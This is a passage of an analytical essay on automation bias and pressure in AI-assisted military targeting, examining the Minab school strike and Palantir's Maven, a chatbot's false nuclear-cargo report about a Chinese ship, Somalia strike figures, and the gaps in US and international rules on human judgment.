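If the officers' account is right, "automation bias" may still be the wrong name for what happened. An officer who believes that Lavender is nearly always right is relying on it too much. But if commanders know that one name in ten is wrong and tell officers to approve names quickly anyway, they have accepted the errors as policy, and warning officers about automation bias would do little to change that policy. The public evidence can't show how many approvals came from overreliance and how many from policy. The Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system can't show this either,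 because the participants had no commander demanding more targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* reports 168 deaths.

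The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. American records still listed the school as a military site, although it had separate walls and entrances by 2017. The missiles also hit the compound next door. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) found that the school and the compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days, which suggests that the United States aimed at the school rather than hitting it with missiles meant for another target.

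An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, *The New York Times* found that the targeting staff relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school.

That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. A picture taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, and a satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the staff had bad data because they used an older or poorer picture, or someone looked at a picture that showed these signs and missed them.

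### Whether Maven nominated the school

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff plan and coordinate operations, including strikes. More than 100,000 people in the US military use it, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day.

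This wording leaves open whether Maven ranked the site highly by itself or staff chose the site and used Maven to organise the paperwork. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March report in *The Washington Post* that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. That report describes the campaign as a whole and doesn't settle how the school got onto the list. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said people made the final decisions about what to attack.

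In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans for the strike. The wrong label was in the records before Maven received them, so the software didn't create the target. But Maven may still have moved the bad entry up the list, or its recommendation may have made people less likely to question the entry.

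Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. If so, this was an omission error, though it differs from the ones in Skitka's flight simulator, where the aid was supposed to announce every event and sometimes didn't. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, so the staff may have expected warnings that the software wasn't designed to give.

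PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet, so its framing deserves caution. If the CNN report is right, it changes this diagnosis, because some people received an alert and overrode it rather than waiting for one. Both accounts could be true if commanders saw the warnings and the staff using Maven didn't.

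### Pressure and missing reviewers

The administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how they fitted the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this work took minutes.

Compiling the target list faster didn't have to leave less time for checking it. Comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image, at ten minutes per target, would have taken about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could have finished in one eight-hour shift. Ten minutes may not have been enough, but the painted walls and playground markings were visible from space.

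The people most likely to do such a check had mostly gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning.

Such reviews normally include developing less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. When the organisation removed the reviewers, it therefore lost a source of alternatives as well as a check on the target. That decision, rather than software, directly narrowed the options in this case.

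Attacking at night, an option Amnesty mentions, might have saved the children even if nobody had discovered the mistake, because the school would have been empty. Planners who thought the building was a barracks might have rejected this option for military reasons, such as losing surprise on the first day. No public account shows whether they considered it.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the Minab strike, followed by pressure from above. Automation bias is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of anonymous descriptions of an investigation the Pentagon hasn't released. Lawmakers had asked whether a person verified the target, and were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times reported on the strike.

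### Changes to Maven and later findings

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, checking for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the features had already caught some anomalies.

This gives staff roughly the warning they had apparently expected. It could also make them more confident when no warning appears, which would make an occasional missed error harder to catch. That risk is hard to judge from the number of anomalies caught without knowing the number missed. The new features couldn't have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had also connected the system that held it. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

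United Nations investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. Its own investigation, which began in March, had been nearly complete for months but was still unpublished. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

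### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the claim came from a chatbot's mistake.

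The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. More experienced analysts later checked the underlying information and found the mistake.

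The analyst's behavior looks more like automation bias than anything known about Minab does. The manifest and the intercepts were available, and they would apparently have contradicted the chatbot if read carefully. But CNN's sources don't say what the analyst checked or already believed. Someone who expected to find weapons shipments during a war with Iran might have accepted the chatbot's answer because it confirmed a suspicion.

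The commanders, by contrast, had a document in the standard format of an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. If they didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim, they were trusting a colleague who would normally have done the analysis, rather than deferring to a machine. The second use of AI mattered because it removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious.

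Organisational pressure probably also played a part. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, they also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. There was no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

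Commanders usually have more time to decide about a ship carrying suspicious cargo than about an approaching missile. They could have followed the ship, asked a second analyst to read the manifest, or raised the matter with China. The published accounts don't show which of these they considered. The closer look that stopped the operation seems to have taken little effort and could have happened before any aircraft took off.

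Nearly all of the story's wide coverage repeats CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also attributes the account to CNN, so it isn't independent confirmation.

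The main development since then is a letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They asked that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to investigate both the ship and Minab. The senators rely on press reports and add no evidence about either case. They refer, with appropriate caution, to a "potential" hallucination by the AI.

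### More targets and the option not to strike

A list of recommended targets rarely includes the option of leaving a lawful target alone. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that software weakens this kind of restraint. The time it took to find targets used to limit attacks. When software removes that limit, armies hold back only if commanders choose to, and commanders may not do so often enough to compensate.

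In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that staff had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day. He said the army attacked half of the machine's targets, which would mean it struck as many in a day as staff had once found in a year. Kochavi presented this as an achievement, and the figures do not show that the strikes were unlawful.

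A long list of targets may also change which choice needs a reason. Without a list, nothing happens until someone finds a target and proposes a strike. With 100 approved targets on a screen, a commander can still leave 60 alone, but may have to explain why, because not striking them departs from the plan. Judges had a similar worry about explaining a lenient decision that went wrong.

Whether more target recommendations lead to more harm depends on what limits the number of strikes. Suppose an army has enough bombs for 50 strikes. Software that finds 200 lawful targets instead of 50 lets it choose the 50 furthest from civilians, which could reduce harm. But if the army has plenty of bombs and too few targets, the same software could lead to 200 strikes. Shereshevsky and Shany's argument is strongest in the second case.

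Political leaders asked for an overwhelming attack on Iran, and AI made it easier to supply the targets. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets far faster than people could. But the demand for so many strikes came first, and the military might have met much of it with older target lists and more staff.

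Somalia allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found no evidence that early military AI had reduced such harm. The newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) gives the figures for the two years before and after Maven's arrival.

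| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Documented civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If civilian deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. This split fits the concern about scale better than a concern about accuracy alone.

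But the comparison can't isolate Maven's effect. In the same period, the United States loosened its targeting rules, declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The counts are also minimums, and better documentation in later years would raise them.

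### What the rules ask of the person who approves

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and those who authorise or use the weapons must follow the law of war.

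The directive doesn't define "appropriate" by a number of seconds, a list of checks or a set of options. It also applies to weapons, while Maven is software that helps people choose targets. An officer who compares five plans and one who quickly approves the first could both comply, as long as the weapon met the requirements.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, addresses the problem more directly. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and calls for training people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it relies mainly on training to address the bias. Training is unlikely to be enough by itself, since doctors in the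 trial in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of instruction. The declaration includes no provision for displaying alternatives.

The United Nations talks have concentrated on weapons that act without a person. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. More than 100 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia objected, and the convention requires consensus. According to Banner and Backbone, the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that is due by 2028 and might not contain any legal obligations.

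Even a strong treaty might not have applied to the Minab strike. The definition under discussion covers systems that identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. People approved the target and launched the missiles, so the strike would have fallen outside that definition even if Maven had nominated the school.

The closest thing to a duty to consider alternatives is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which dates from 1977. It requires attackers to verify targets and to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. A commander can hardly meet the last two requirements without comparing options, but the article doesn't specify what a computer should display. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified the protocol,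 although many of its rules on precautions also bind them as customary law.

None of these rules requires software to show the approving officer a second target, a smaller weapon or the option of waiting. A source familiar with American policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how having a person in the loop would prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's civilian-harm reviews did produce lower-risk options for strikes and had become routine, but they were never mandatory.
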